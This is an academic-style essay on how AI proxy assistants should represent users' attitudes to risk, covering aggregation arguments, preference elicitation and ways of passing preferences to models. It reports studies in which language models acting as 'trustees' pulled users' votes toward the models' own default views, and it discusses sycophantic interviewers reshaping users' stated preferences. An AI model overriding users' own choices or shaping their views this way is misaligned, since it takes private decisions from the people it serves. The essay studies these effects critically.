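Someone who can't spare £100 may reasonably refuse. But suppose a developer has 100 users, and each user's assistant takes one such bet on its own coin. Together the users can expect to gain 100 × £50 = £5,000. They lose money overall only if they win 33 bets or fewer (33 wins and 67 losses come to £6,600 − £6,700 = −£100), which has a probability of about 0.04 per cent. It would seem absurd for the developer to refuse all 100 bets.

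Thoma makes the same argument about saving lives. A rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, which she thinks is neither irrational nor immoral. But over 100 independent cases, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the risk saves 150 on average, with the same 0.04 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100.

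In Thoma's other example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in another car. If cars face this choice 100,000 times, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. Developers usually build artificial agents to maximise the expected value of some measure of success. She argues that in doing so they tacitly adopt the perspective of whoever controls the whole fleet.

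These calculations rely on the bets being independent. If all 100 assistants bet on the same coin, the group either gains £20,000 or loses £10,000, and the chance of a loss is 50 per cent. Assistants that run on one model could easily create the same problem by buying the same shares on the same morning. The developer would then have no statistical reason to be bolder than the users.

Another difficulty is that the £5,000 doesn't belong to any one person. About 50 users lose £100 each, and the other users' gains don't help them. If the users agreed to share the winnings, each could expect to gain about £50 with almost no risk, and even a cautious person might accept. Without that agreement, Kate still faces a single toss. The rescue centre is different because it serves a whole population, and people who don't know which accident they might be in have a better chance of rescue under the risky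 policy.

One person may also face a long series of bets. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, which many people would refuse once but accept 100 times. Each toss is worth $125 on average (their report gives $250), and 100 tosses still carry a 7 per cent chance of an overall loss. So an assistant that makes many small bets for Kate has some reason, even from her own perspective, to be bolder than she would be about any single bet.

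But totals aren't always what matters to her. With the original figures of 22 units for a meal at Restaurant A and 10 at B, trying A on 100 evenings would have about an 82 per cent chance of beating B in total value. But she would go without dinner on about 50 of those evenings, and she may not accept that a good meal on Friday makes up for no meal on Tuesday.

Thoma gives arguments both for treating each case separately and for treating it as part of the total. It seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that makes sense only as one of thousands. Reasonable people also disagree about risk, which is a reason for companies and governments to let them decide for themselves. But designers settle thousands of cases at once, and deferring to cautious users will almost certainly make the total outcome worse. Two owners may also use identical cars in the same way, and it seems unfair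 to blame only the one who happens to meet an emergency. Thoma concludes that both options have serious drawbacks, and that designers can't avoid the choice by saying that everyone shares responsibility, since they must still decide which way to treat each case.

Choosing between the user's perspective and the developer's is easier for a proxy assistant than for a car. The user usually bears the results of what the assistant does in her name, so her perspective should normally prevail. The case for the developer's perspective is stronger when the results fall on the public. Thoma's account of paternalism supports this division, because she holds that imposing a choice on people is paternalistic only if the choice was rightfully theirs. A fixed setting in Kate's proxy takes a private decision away from her, unlike a fixed setting in a rescue centre.

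### Delegates and trustees

Users can also be wrong about what is good for them, and a proxy that copies them faithfully repeats the mistake. *From Delegates to Trustees* reports an experiment in which a language model votes according to its own estimate of a person's interests, as a trustee would, instead of predicting how that person would vote.

GPT-4o first wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on their behalf. As delegates, the models predicted each person's vote. As trustees, they gave scores from 0 to 100 to the consequences of a yes and of a no for that person. One version of the trustee combined a short-term and a long-term score:

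value = s × short-term score + (1 − s) × long-term score

Here s is the weight on the short term. The trustee voted for the option with the higher value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for some voter a limit on carbon emissions scores 30 in the short term and 70 in the long term, while rejecting it scores 60 and 50. The limit is worth 70 − 40s and rejection 50 + 10s, so the trustee supports the limit whenever s is below 0.4. The other version scored six periods of five years and gave less weight to the later ones.

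The researchers used some policies on which experts broadly agree and others on which they don't. The five consensus issues were carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. The contested policies included a higher minimum wage, stricter regulation of abortion and more immigration. The models also voted without a biography. These default votes matched the experts' views on every consensus issue and tended to be liberal on the contested ones.

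On contested policies, acting as a trustee moved every model's votes towards its own default:

| Agreement with the model default, per cent | Delegate | Trustee weighted to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku | 65 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 73 |

Average support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59 to 92 per cent. On the consensus issues, a similar shift brought most of the models closer to the experts, with support for limiting carbon emissions rising from 75 per cent to nearly 100. Agreement with the experts rose by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet but only 4 for Claude Haiku. It fell for GPT-4o mini, whose answers on tariffs and modified food changed with the wording of the question.

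The trustees were thus more accurate only in that they agreed more with experts, and even this doesn't show that they reasoned better. The defaults already matched the experts on all five consensus issues, so a model that merely drifted towards its default would have shown the same improvement. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need issues on which the default and the experts disagree.

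The shift was also uneven and, as in the toy model, was largest for the users who began furthest from the default. On contested policies, votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles agreed with the default 19 per cent of the time under the delegate and 62 per cent under the trustee, which closed about half the gap. Agreement rose from 78 to 81 per cent for independents and fell from 92 to 86 per cent for Democrats. It rose from 54 to 76 per cent for people earning under $50,000 and from 73 to 78 per cent for those earning over $100,000.

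The voters were imaginary, so nobody could check whether the delegate had predicted them correctly or whether the trustee had served their interests. Real users might endorse some of the trustee's votes after hearing the reasons for them. The researchers want developers to tell users if an assistant behaves like a trustee. This would partly answer the charge of paternalism, because someone who asks an assistant to put her retirement ahead of this month's budget has chosen the weighting, s, herself. But the model still produces the scores of 30 and 70, so she would need to see them too before she could dispute its idea of her interests.

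### When users disagree with themselves

Deference is difficult when two of the user's attitudes conflict. A saver who wants every holding to be safe may also want to avoid the risk of having too little money when she retires, and copying the first attitude would work against the second. Over the period covered by the Charles Schwab figures, $10,000 would have grown to $389,519 in the conservative portfolio and $892,028 in the aggressive one.

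The way an assistant learns can settle this conflict without anyone noticing. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that if a cautious user rates every investment decision, the assistant will learn to make only safe ones, against her long-term interest. A developer could instead show her what each policy would probably mean for her at retirement and ask which kind of caution matters more to her. The assistant would then be helping her resolve the conflict and would not need to overrule her.

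People also change over the years. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, discusses AI advisers that help people live by their own values. Such an adviser must either follow the user's values as they change or keep to the ones she started with, and Lang calls the difficulty of choosing the "anchoring problem". His proposed adviser keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she would like to be, and advises her on how to narrow the gap.

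Suppose a user wants to be a vegetarian but has lapsed, and a host offers her a meat dish. The adviser reminds her of her goal, and she replies that she doesn't hold that value. Lang sees three possible explanations. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the beginning, she may have changed her mind, or she may still hold the value and be making an excuse for not living up to it. The adviser will mistake excuses for changes of mind if it always accepts such denials, and will hold her to values she has given up if it never does.

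Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user discuss the apparent change and give each other reasons. A sudden, large and unexplained change needs more justification than a small one with an obvious cause. If the user feels that she has betrayed herself, she probably still holds the old value. If she feels distant from it, that suggests a real change. These signs can mislead. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, yet few readers would want an adviser to hold him to his earlier beliefs. When the evidence is unclear, Lang would have the adviser wait before revising its model of the user. He presents the method as a middle way between paternalism and docility.

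The philosopher Matthieu Queloz doubts that the user and the adviser are equals in such a discussion. An adviser with a perfect memory could tell the user that she had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and she might find that hard to resist. Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, and that it would be equally hard to resist if it came from 30 friends and relatives or from the user's own diary.

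His reply is right about what she used to value, but it doesn't settle what she values now. The record would contain the same 132 occasions if she had changed her mind this morning. Long stability makes a sudden change less likely, which gives the adviser a reason to ask about it, but not to reject her answer. The adviser could also influence the user in the wrong direction. Lang himself notes that users may believe false claims about themselves because they trust the machine, and that such beliefs can then become true.

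Co-reasoning also needs the user to be present, but a proxy often acts because she is away. If the host writes beforehand to ask what she eats, her proxy may have to reply without consulting her. The safest rule is to use the last preference she confirmed after some thought, and to replace it as soon as she gives a different instruction. If the assistant suspects that the new instruction is only an excuse, it can raise this with her in private. Its reply to the host should still give her decision, even if it infers that she really wants something else.

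## Finding out what the user prefers

Before an assistant can copy Kate's attitude to risk, someone has to find out what that attitude is. Stated preferences are those a person reports, and revealed preferences are those inferred from her choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues add deep preferences, the ones that would best satisfy her values and commitments, but set them aside because they are the hardest to elicit.

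A user's stated preferences can differ from those her behaviour reveals. She may call herself careful but still reach the boarding gate as it closes. Clatterbuck and colleagues leave open which of the two a proxy should follow. The user may want it to follow what she says rather than what she does, but people are sometimes wrong about their own preferences, and then their behaviour is the better guide.

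A measurement method can be invalid or unreliable. A valid method measures the attitude the developer wants to know about, and a reliable one gives the same result when someone repeats it. A bathroom scale that always adds five kilograms is reliable but not valid.

### Asking, observing and using group data

The simplest method is to ask the user. A travel assistant could ask how early she usually gets to the airport, how often she misses flights, and when she arrived for each of her last ten departures. Answers about particular trips are the least reliable, because people forget details, such as the options they turned down, and remember surprising or bad experiences best. People also like to make themselves look good, though perhaps less so to a machine.

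Clatterbuck and colleagues have more confidence in questions about general tendencies. They cite a German survey by Dohmen and colleagues, which asked about 22,000 people how willing they were to take risks. The answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's overall attitude to risk, as did facts such as traffic offences, smoking and choice of occupation.

An assistant can also observe the user's choices. With access to a trading app, it can see which shares she bought and what the others cost that day. Observation doesn't rely on her memory, and the recorded choices are of the same kind as the ones the assistant will make. But the assistant may conclude that she rejected a share she never looked at, so Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking her questions as well, such as which of two trades she thinks was better. Observation also needs a thorough digital record, which may not exist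 for a task like choosing restaurants.

Without any personal information, the assistant can start from population data, such as what people typically spend on car insurance, and adjust for the user's group. Several studies find women more risk averse than men on average, so the assistant might use a more cautious initial setting for women. This stereotypes users, and for Kate it can only be a starting point.

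### Choices between lotteries

Economists often measure attitudes to risk by asking people to choose between gambles. In a multiple price list, each row offers a safer gamble and a riskier one, and the riskier one improves from row to row. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, used ten rows. The safer gamble paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. In both gambles, the chance of the higher prize rose by 10 percentage points a row, from 10 per cent to 100 per cent. The row where a person switches from the safer gamble to the riskier one indicates how cautious she is.

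To turn the switch into a number, Holt and Laury used the utility function

u(x) = x<sup>1−r</sup> / (1 − r)

Here x is an amount of money and r measures aversion to risk. It is zero for someone who is risk neutral, positive for a cautious person and negative for someone who seeks risk. (When r is exactly 1, the function is the natural logarithm.) Suppose Kate picks A six times and then B four times. Her r must lie between about 0.41 and 0.68. With r = 0.5, the function becomes u(x) = 2√x, and the whole list looks like this:

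| Row | Chance of higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | Expected utility of A, r = 0.5 | Expected utility of B, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | 2.56 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | 2.62 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | 2.65 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 2.68 | 2.28 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 2.71 | 2.61 |
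| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 2.74 | 2.94 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 2.77 | 3.27 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 2.80 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | 2.83 | 3.92 |

The calculation for row 6 is:

A: 0.6 × 2√2.00 + 0.4 × 2√1.60 ≈ 2.71

B: 0.6 × 2√3.85 + 0.4 × 2√0.10 ≈ 2.61

Kate therefore picks A in row 6, giving up 51 cents on average to avoid the risk of winning only ten cents. In row 7 the same calculation gives B the higher value, 2.94 to 2.74, so she switches to B. A risk-neutral person compares only the average payoffs and switches two rows earlier.

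The assistant can now make a choice for Kate that she has never faced. Suppose an airline cancels her flight and offers $60 at once. The assistant could refuse and pursue a claim with an even chance of $140 or nothing. The claim is worth $70 on average, so a risk-neutral user would pursue it. For Kate, with r = 0.5, the comparison is:

$60 now: 2√60 ≈ 15.5

The claim: 0.5 × 2√140 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 11.8

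The assistant should take the $60. The claim is worth no more to her than a guaranteed $35, since 2√35 is also about 11.8.

However, Kate's ten answers only place r between 0.41 and 0.68, and 0.5 is one value in that range. The claim is worth as much to her as a guaranteed $43 if r is 0.41, and $16 if r is 0.68. Both are below the $60 offer, so the assistant can accept it without knowing more. An offer of $30 would fall between the two values, and the assistant couldn't tell from her answers whether to accept it.

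Price lists can use outcomes other than money. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a travel assistant could offer a choice between two journeys. One has a 40 per cent chance of taking 14 hours and a 60 per cent chance of taking 16, and the other has a 40 per cent chance of taking 8 hours and a 60 per cent chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a user who cares only about travel time reveals her attitude to risk by choosing. However, a full list demands a lot of concentration, and its order and range may influence the answers.

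Random lottery pairs are easier. The user sees two gambles at a time and picks one. Her answers don't translate directly into a value of r, so the developer has to estimate it statistically, perhaps with an algorithm that chooses each new pair to be as informative as possible.

In ordered lottery selection, the user chooses her favourite from a short menu, much as savers choose among the Charles Schwab portfolios. One menu in the Rethink Priorities report offers a 10 per cent chance of $100, an even chance of $10 or $1, or a certain $4. Kate, whose r is 0.5, would choose the even chance. That single choice would show that her r is between about 0.23 and 0.64. This range is only one and a half times as wide as the range from the ten-row list.

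A developer may learn very little from a badly chosen menu. Dohmen and colleagues asked people to imagine winning 100,000 euros and choosing how much of it to invest, with equal chances that the investment would double or halve. If people consider only their winnings, then under the formula everyone with an r of 0.5 or less should invest the full amount. The question would then not distinguish Kate from someone who is risk neutral.

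### Hypothetical money and real money

An assistant that asks such questions during set-up will probably not pay out the winnings. Holt and Laury tested whether this matters by multiplying all the prizes by 20, sometimes with real money and sometimes hypothetically. Of the 93 people who made both real and hypothetical choices, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 made the same number of safe choices and 7 were less cautious. Smaller groups faced prizes 50 and 90 times the original ones. With the prizes multiplied by 90, 6 of 18 people picked the safe option until the last row to avoid any chance of receiving $9 instead of at least $144.

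In those sessions the high real prizes always came after the other tasks, and other economists objected that the order could have affected the result. Holt and Laury (2005), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects*, answered with an experiment in which most participants saw only one version:

| Average number of safe choices | Original prizes | Prizes 20 times as large |
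|---|---|---|
| Real money | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Hypothetical money | 5.6 | 5.7 |

For small prizes, hypothetical answers were nearly the same as real ones. They differed when the stakes rose, because people didn't foresee how cautious they would become.

Later evidence conflicts with this. *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments* (2023) found no significant differences between paid and unpaid choices in four standard tasks, with private investors, professional investors and students as participants. Hypothetical questions may therefore be less misleading than Clatterbuck and colleagues suppose, although the earlier experiments are still a reason for care when an assistant handles large sums.

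Stakes create a problem even when the money is real. In the formula, multiplying every prize by 20 leaves the choice unchanged, so a person with a fixed r should switch at the same row. In the 2002 experiment, the average number of safe choices instead rose from 5.2 with the original prizes to 6.0, 6.8 and 7.2 with prizes 20, 50 and 90 times as large. Holt and Laury fitted a more flexible function, in which aversion to risk depends on the amount x:

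Aversion to risk at x = r + a(1 − r)x<sup>1−r</sup>

The estimates r = 0.269 and a = 0.029 give a relative risk aversion of about 0.30 at $2, 0.58 at $40 and 1.2 at $180. An assistant that measured Kate's caution with two-dollar prizes would still be right to accept the airline's $60, because greater caution also favors accepting. But it could take far too much risk with her savings.

### How far the methods agree

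Economists have proposed more than 100 ways to measure attitudes to risk. According to *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023), they disagree about why the results differ and which method is most accurate, a problem known as the "risk elicitation puzzle". The same person can look cautious when buying a lottery ticket and adventurous when selling one, because people tend to offer little for a gamble they don't own and demand a lot for one they do. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combines 812 estimates from 166 papers and reports that the results depend systematically on the procedure used.

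A 2014 review by Holt and Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, found that methods of measuring caution differ in how they rank people as well as in how cautious they make people look overall. Kate may look more cautious than Nate on one test and less cautious on the next. A developer could correct for a method that made everybody look equally more cautious, but a uniform correction can't fix a change in ranking.

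Some of the disagreement may be noise. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares people's choices between gambles with the values they put on those gambles. It notes that a test for stable preferences relies on assumptions about random error and about how people differ, so the test may fail only because those assumptions are wrong. The paper still finds deviations from stable preferences, but people were not more cautious in choices than in valuations, as had been expected. It recommends using several techniques.

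The largest body of evidence comes from *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 358 measures and data from 579,114 people who had answered at least one measure more than once. The measures are of three kinds: questions about people's willingness to take risks, questions about how often they do risky things, and behavioural tasks such as lottery choices.

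| Type of measure | Reliability | Average correlation with others of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Reliability here is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. The behavioural tasks were much less reliable than the questions, and less reliable even than measures of mood. The reliability of reports of how often people do something ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks.

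Correlations between different types of measure were about 0.1 or less. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures* gives 0.5 as the usual minimum for two measures meant to capture the same thing. Poor reliability does not explain the shortfall, because if willingness questions and behavioural tasks measured exactly the same attitude, their reliabilities would still allow a correlation of about √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39. They probably measure different things, so a developer can't substitute one for the other.

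Combining measures can make the result more stable. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components of human risk preference* used a general factor derived from 39 measures, and people's scores on it had a reliability of 0.85 over six months. This is encouraging for research, but few users would complete 39 tests before giving an assistant a routine task.

### Which methods to trust

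Clatterbuck and colleagues consider actual behaviour more valid than hypothetical choices, and general self-reports and track records more reliable than lottery choices. They advise against relying on hypothetical lotteries at all. Developers who use them anyway should keep the questions coarse, draw them from the task the assistant will perform, and make them resemble real decisions. The choice of method also affects how the developer passes the result to the assistant, since self-reports are easy to turn into instructions and lottery choices are better suited to training.

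Their own proposal starts by having the user rate her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Her answer puts her in one of five classes. For an international flight, the assistant might get her to the airport six hours early if she answers 0 or 1, three hours early if she answers 4 to 6, and one hour early if she answers 9 or 10. The assistant then adjusts to what she does, but only within the same kind of task, so her habits at airports don't affect how it handles her pension.

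The meta-analysis supports their preference for self-reports because of their reliability. It gives less support to predicting behaviour from a general answer, because the correlations between the two were low. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, which surveyed 760 people. General willingness to take risks was related to how often people took them, but it no longer helped to predict that frequency once the model included other traits. Attitudes to health risks and social risks did help, and impulsivity was the strongest predictor. The survey relied on self-reports collected at one time, and its general scale was longer than the single question that Clatterbuck and colleagues propose.

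A developer could therefore ask the 0-to-10 question separately for each kind of task. Dohmen and colleagues did this for careers, sport, driving, health and money, and found correlations of about 0.5 between the answers. With correlations of that size, one answer is a useful first guess about another, but the developer would still need to ask both questions.

The finding about impulsivity is also a reason not to copy users' behaviour without asking them. If Kate's worst purchases were impulsive, an assistant trained on her bank statements would learn to repeat them. She may want a proxy that shares her considered attitude to risk but not her lapses, and only she can say which purchases were lapses.

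### Interviews by a language model

A price list might show that Kate is cautious about money, but it can't show why, or whether she would take a risk on an ordinary Friday that she would refuse on her mother's birthday. A language model can ask about such things in conversation and follow up on unexpected answers, as Habermolt's interviews do for political opinions. But the model's replies can also change the attitude it is recording, and the assistant would then be influencing the user.

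In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured how far conversations with language models change people's views and compared the changes with those in deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answer questions, read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the original questions again. The idea is that most people would accept this process as a fair way to change someone's mind, even if they disagree about which opinion is correct.

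The experiment covered 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. Each of 4,088 participants in the United States gave their views, talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and gave their views again. Three quarters of them discussed the proposals with the model, while the rest formed a control group and talked about travel.

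The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of those participants said the model had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved in either direction by an average of 0.94 points on American political issues and 1.30 points on chatbots. Some of that movement was the ordinary inconsistency of people answering the same question twice, but opinions shifted significantly more than in the control group.

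On average, views tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, while the control group showed no such association. Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' influence was broadly desirable, though they warn that models may change minds through a different process. The polls brought people's opinions closer together, whereas opinions were slightly more spread out after the conversations with models, though the increase was not significantly larger than in the control group. One possible reason for the spread is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, but the experiment didn't test this. A sycophantic interviewer could turn Kate's mild preference for caution into a strong one and then record the strong preference as her own.

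Even good influence is a problem when measuring what a user prefers. If the interview gives Kate a better-informed opinion and she keeps it, her profile should contain it. If the effect fades after a week, her proxy will continue to express an opinion she no longer holds. The experiment measured views before and after a single conversation, so it can't distinguish these cases.

Its figures also can't be applied directly to interviews, because the participants treated the models as partners in a discussion, and an interviewer that only asks questions might have less effect. The proposals didn't measure attitudes to risk either. But the six models had very similar effects on people's views, which should worry developers. If interviewers behave in the same way, a second interview with another model could shift Kate's answers in the same direction, and developers could mistake the agreement between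 the two profiles for accuracy.

A safer check is to ask Kate the same few questions before the interview, right after it and some weeks later. A comparison group could answer them at the same times without being interviewed, to show how much people's answers vary anyway. If Kate's answers change by more than that, the developer can show her the earlier and later versions and ask which one her assistant should use.

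## Passing the user's preferences to the assistant

Once Kate has confirmed her profile, the developer has to make her assistant use it. The developer can put the profile in the prompt, which is the text a model receives with each request, or train the model on it, which changes the numbers that determine the model's response to any text. Kate can read and edit a prompt in a minute. Training can pick up patterns that she could never put into words, but nobody can find one of those patterns in the trained model and delete it.

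### Written instructions

The simplest method is for the user to say what she wants. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example "Make a restaurant reservation for me, and be risk averse!" Kate can write an instruction like this once, and the software can attach it to every later request. This method needs no data beyond her own words, and she can correct the instruction by rewriting it.

Instructions fail if Kate doesn't know her attitude to risk or can't describe it. Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that language models tend to apply an instruction too widely. If she asks for caution about her mother's birthday dinner, the assistant may become cautious about ordinary Fridays too.

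A word such as "cautious" also has no fixed strength. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, with prompts in a neutral, a bold and a cautious tone. These are the scores of three of them, with higher numbers meaning more willingness to take risks:

| Model | Neutral | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
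| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

The two "Instruct" models, which are trained to follow instructions, went from average to one end of the scale or the other. The plain Llama model moved much less. Wang and colleagues conclude that prompts change a model's attitude qualitatively but not quantitatively. A moderately cautious user would have to find wording with a moderate effect, and might have to find it again whenever the developer changed the model.

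If the user says nothing about risk, the assistant uses the model's default attitude to it. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), all but one of the models tested were risk averse to some degree. In its written reasoning, one model, Llama, treated the decision-maker's risk attitude as unspecified and chose a default, which was sometimes risk averse and sometimes risk neutral, depending on the stakes.

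### Memory and written descriptions

An assistant with a memory stores information from earlier conversations and retrieves some of it when the user makes a new request. Xu and colleagues separate explicit preferences, which the user has stated, from implicit ones, which the assistant infers from her behaviour. If the product shows Kate what it has stored, she can easily check a sentence such as "prefers restaurants that take reservations". An inference is harder to check, because she may not know what the assistant based it on.

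An accurate memory helps only if the assistant retrieves the relevant part of it. Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, gave several memory systems the same facts about the same people and compared the ten facts each selected as most relevant to a question. On average, two systems' selections overlapped by 8.3 per cent, and in 36 per cent of comparisons they had no fact in common. Two assistants could therefore hold identical records of Kate and act on different parts of them.

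Gulaya proposes giving the model a "behavioral specification", a document of about 5,000 words that describes how a person reasons. It might include a pattern such as "spiritual integrity over social cost". The study used the autobiographies of 14 historical figures, from Saint Augustine to the Yankton Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša. Software wrote a specification from half of each book. Claude Haiku 4.5 then predicted how the person would respond to situations from the other half, and a panel of five language models scored its predictions against the text: 1 for a refusal or an irrelevant answer, 2 for a wrong prediction, 3 for the right domain but the wrong outcome, 4 for the right general direction and 5 for the specific outcome.

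The baseline was the same model with no information about the person. For the nine people it knew least about, the average gains over the baseline were:

| Information given to the model | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Specification | 0.68 |
| Specification and all the facts extracted from the text | 0.89 |
| Full text of the half used to write the specification | 0.91 |

The specification therefore provided about 75 per cent of the text's benefit in about one twenty-fifth of the length. It helped most with questions that required interpretation, but could make answers worse when a question only called for a fact.

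The specification's content mattered, but not all of the gain depended on using the right person's specification. In a control test, the correct specification raised scores by 0.35 points, one from a randomly chosen person raised them by 0.15, and one from a deliberately mismatched person lowered them by 0.25.

The scoring also rewards a model for answering at all. Refusals made up 93 per cent of the responses that scored 1, so a model could gain a point by guessing wrongly instead of declining. The nine people all had baselines of 2 or less, so even with the specification and the facts their average stayed below 3. Yet the share of responses that hedged fell from 41.2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Low scores with so little hedging are worrying in a proxy, which would seldom express doubt to Kate's colleagues even when it was wrong about her.

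No human judges checked the scores, and Gulaya calls such a check the most important follow-up. Gulaya is affiliated with Base Layer, which develops the software that wrote the specifications, so the study is a developer's test of its own product.

A user can at least inspect a written specification. Kate could read 5,000 words in about 20 minutes and strike out what is false. But a summary can lose information in ways she might not notice, as *Synthetic Personalities* shows. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich built twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. They used existing survey answers and were not testing a product of their own. Each twin received 38 demographic facts and up to 728 other answers, then answered 183 questions the researchers had held back.

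The twins received this information either as a written summary or as the original questions and answers. One woman was asked whether she gets annoyed when others distract her, and chose the lowest of six points, "does not apply at all". Her summary said only that she does not react annoyed, which would fit several points on the scale. When the twins had all the data, they were more accurate with the original answers than with the summary, whichever model was used, by up to 9.8 percentage points. The original answers also took up 2.8 times as much space in the prompt.

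The best twins, which used the model Gemma 4, reached an accuracy of 78.8 per cent. This measure gives partial credit, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83 per cent. The researchers measured the baseline with another model, Qwen 3:

| Information given to Qwen 3 | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| No profile | 65–66 |
| Demographic facts | 70.6 |
| Demographic facts and all 728 answers | 76.2 |

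The twins could thus get most of the score without any information about the person. The profile did more to help them rank people in the right order on each question. With no profile, the correlation between twins' and people's answers was zero, because every twin gave the same answers. It rose to 0.27 with demographic facts, to 0.50 with the full profile, and to 0.59 when Qwen 3 also reasoned before answering.

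Randomly chosen questions worked just as well as the same number of questions on which people differ most, which the researchers had expected to be the most useful. This suggests that a user's existing records may be useful to a developer even if nobody designed them for the purpose.

### Imitating past behaviour

In imitation learning, a developer trains a model on records of what the user did. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, reproduces the user's actions. If Kate got to the airport three hours early for each of her last ten flights, her assistant will plan for three hours next time. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out the goal behind the actions. An assistant trained this way might infer that Kate minds missing a flight much more than waiting, and so leave extra time for an important train as well.

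That inference could be wrong. Kate may arrive early only because the airport bus runs every two hours, and the same ten records would fit both explanations. Cloning avoids this mistake but gives little guidance about situations that aren't in the records.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe several difficulties with the data. Someone has to turn behaviour into a form the model can learn from, which is easy for moves in a board game but hard for a tactful email. The developer must also choose between a few good examples and many of mixed quality. And if every example is a success, the assistant won't learn how to recover when a plan starts to go wrong.

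Kate can inspect the records and delete any she considers lapses. After each correction, she would have to test the model on new decisions because she can't inspect what it learned from the records.

### Should the user state her preferences or show them?

A language model can also use the user's past choices without being trained on them, if the developer puts them in the prompt. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared this with instructions in the user's own words. They are economists at Monash University, which funded the study, and they tested models built by outside companies.

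The final sample was 267 US adults, who each chose between two lotteries 13 times and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look at their earlier choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. One agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, received the instructions, and another received the 13 choices. The participants then chose in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare their choices with the agents' predictions. Their bonus could depend on an agent's choice, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

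| Information used | New choices predicted correctly, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| The participant's own instructions | 71 |
| The participant's 13 past choices | 74 |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73 |
| An expected-utility formula fitted to those choices | 75 |

The agent given past choices did better than the one given instructions by 0.4 choices in 13, a small but statistically significant difference. Even the agent given past choices did better than one given no information by only 1.2 choices in 13.

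The expected-utility formula was the one from the previous section, with an allowance for random error. It did as well as Claude, and the two made the same prediction 80 per cent of the time. For choices between lotteries, then, a developer could use the formula instead of a language model. Unlike the formula, a language model can also read a restaurant's cancellation policy, but this experiment didn't test that.

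Ellis and Huang attribute the gap between choices and instructions mainly to people finding instructions hard to write. Their best evidence is that Claude, working from the same 13 choices, wrote instructions that worked almost as well as the choices themselves, so text can evidently carry the information. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. Participants used words such as "highest" and "chance" more often, while Claude more often used "expected" and "value".

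They also found that the more a participant's instructions resembled Claude's, the smaller the difference between the two agents tended to be. This is weaker evidence, because the resemblance accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in that difference. The result for AI-written instructions also depends on which model writes them. Instructions written by GPT-5.4 were no better than the participants' own, but GPT-5.4 did well when it followed Claude's instructions.

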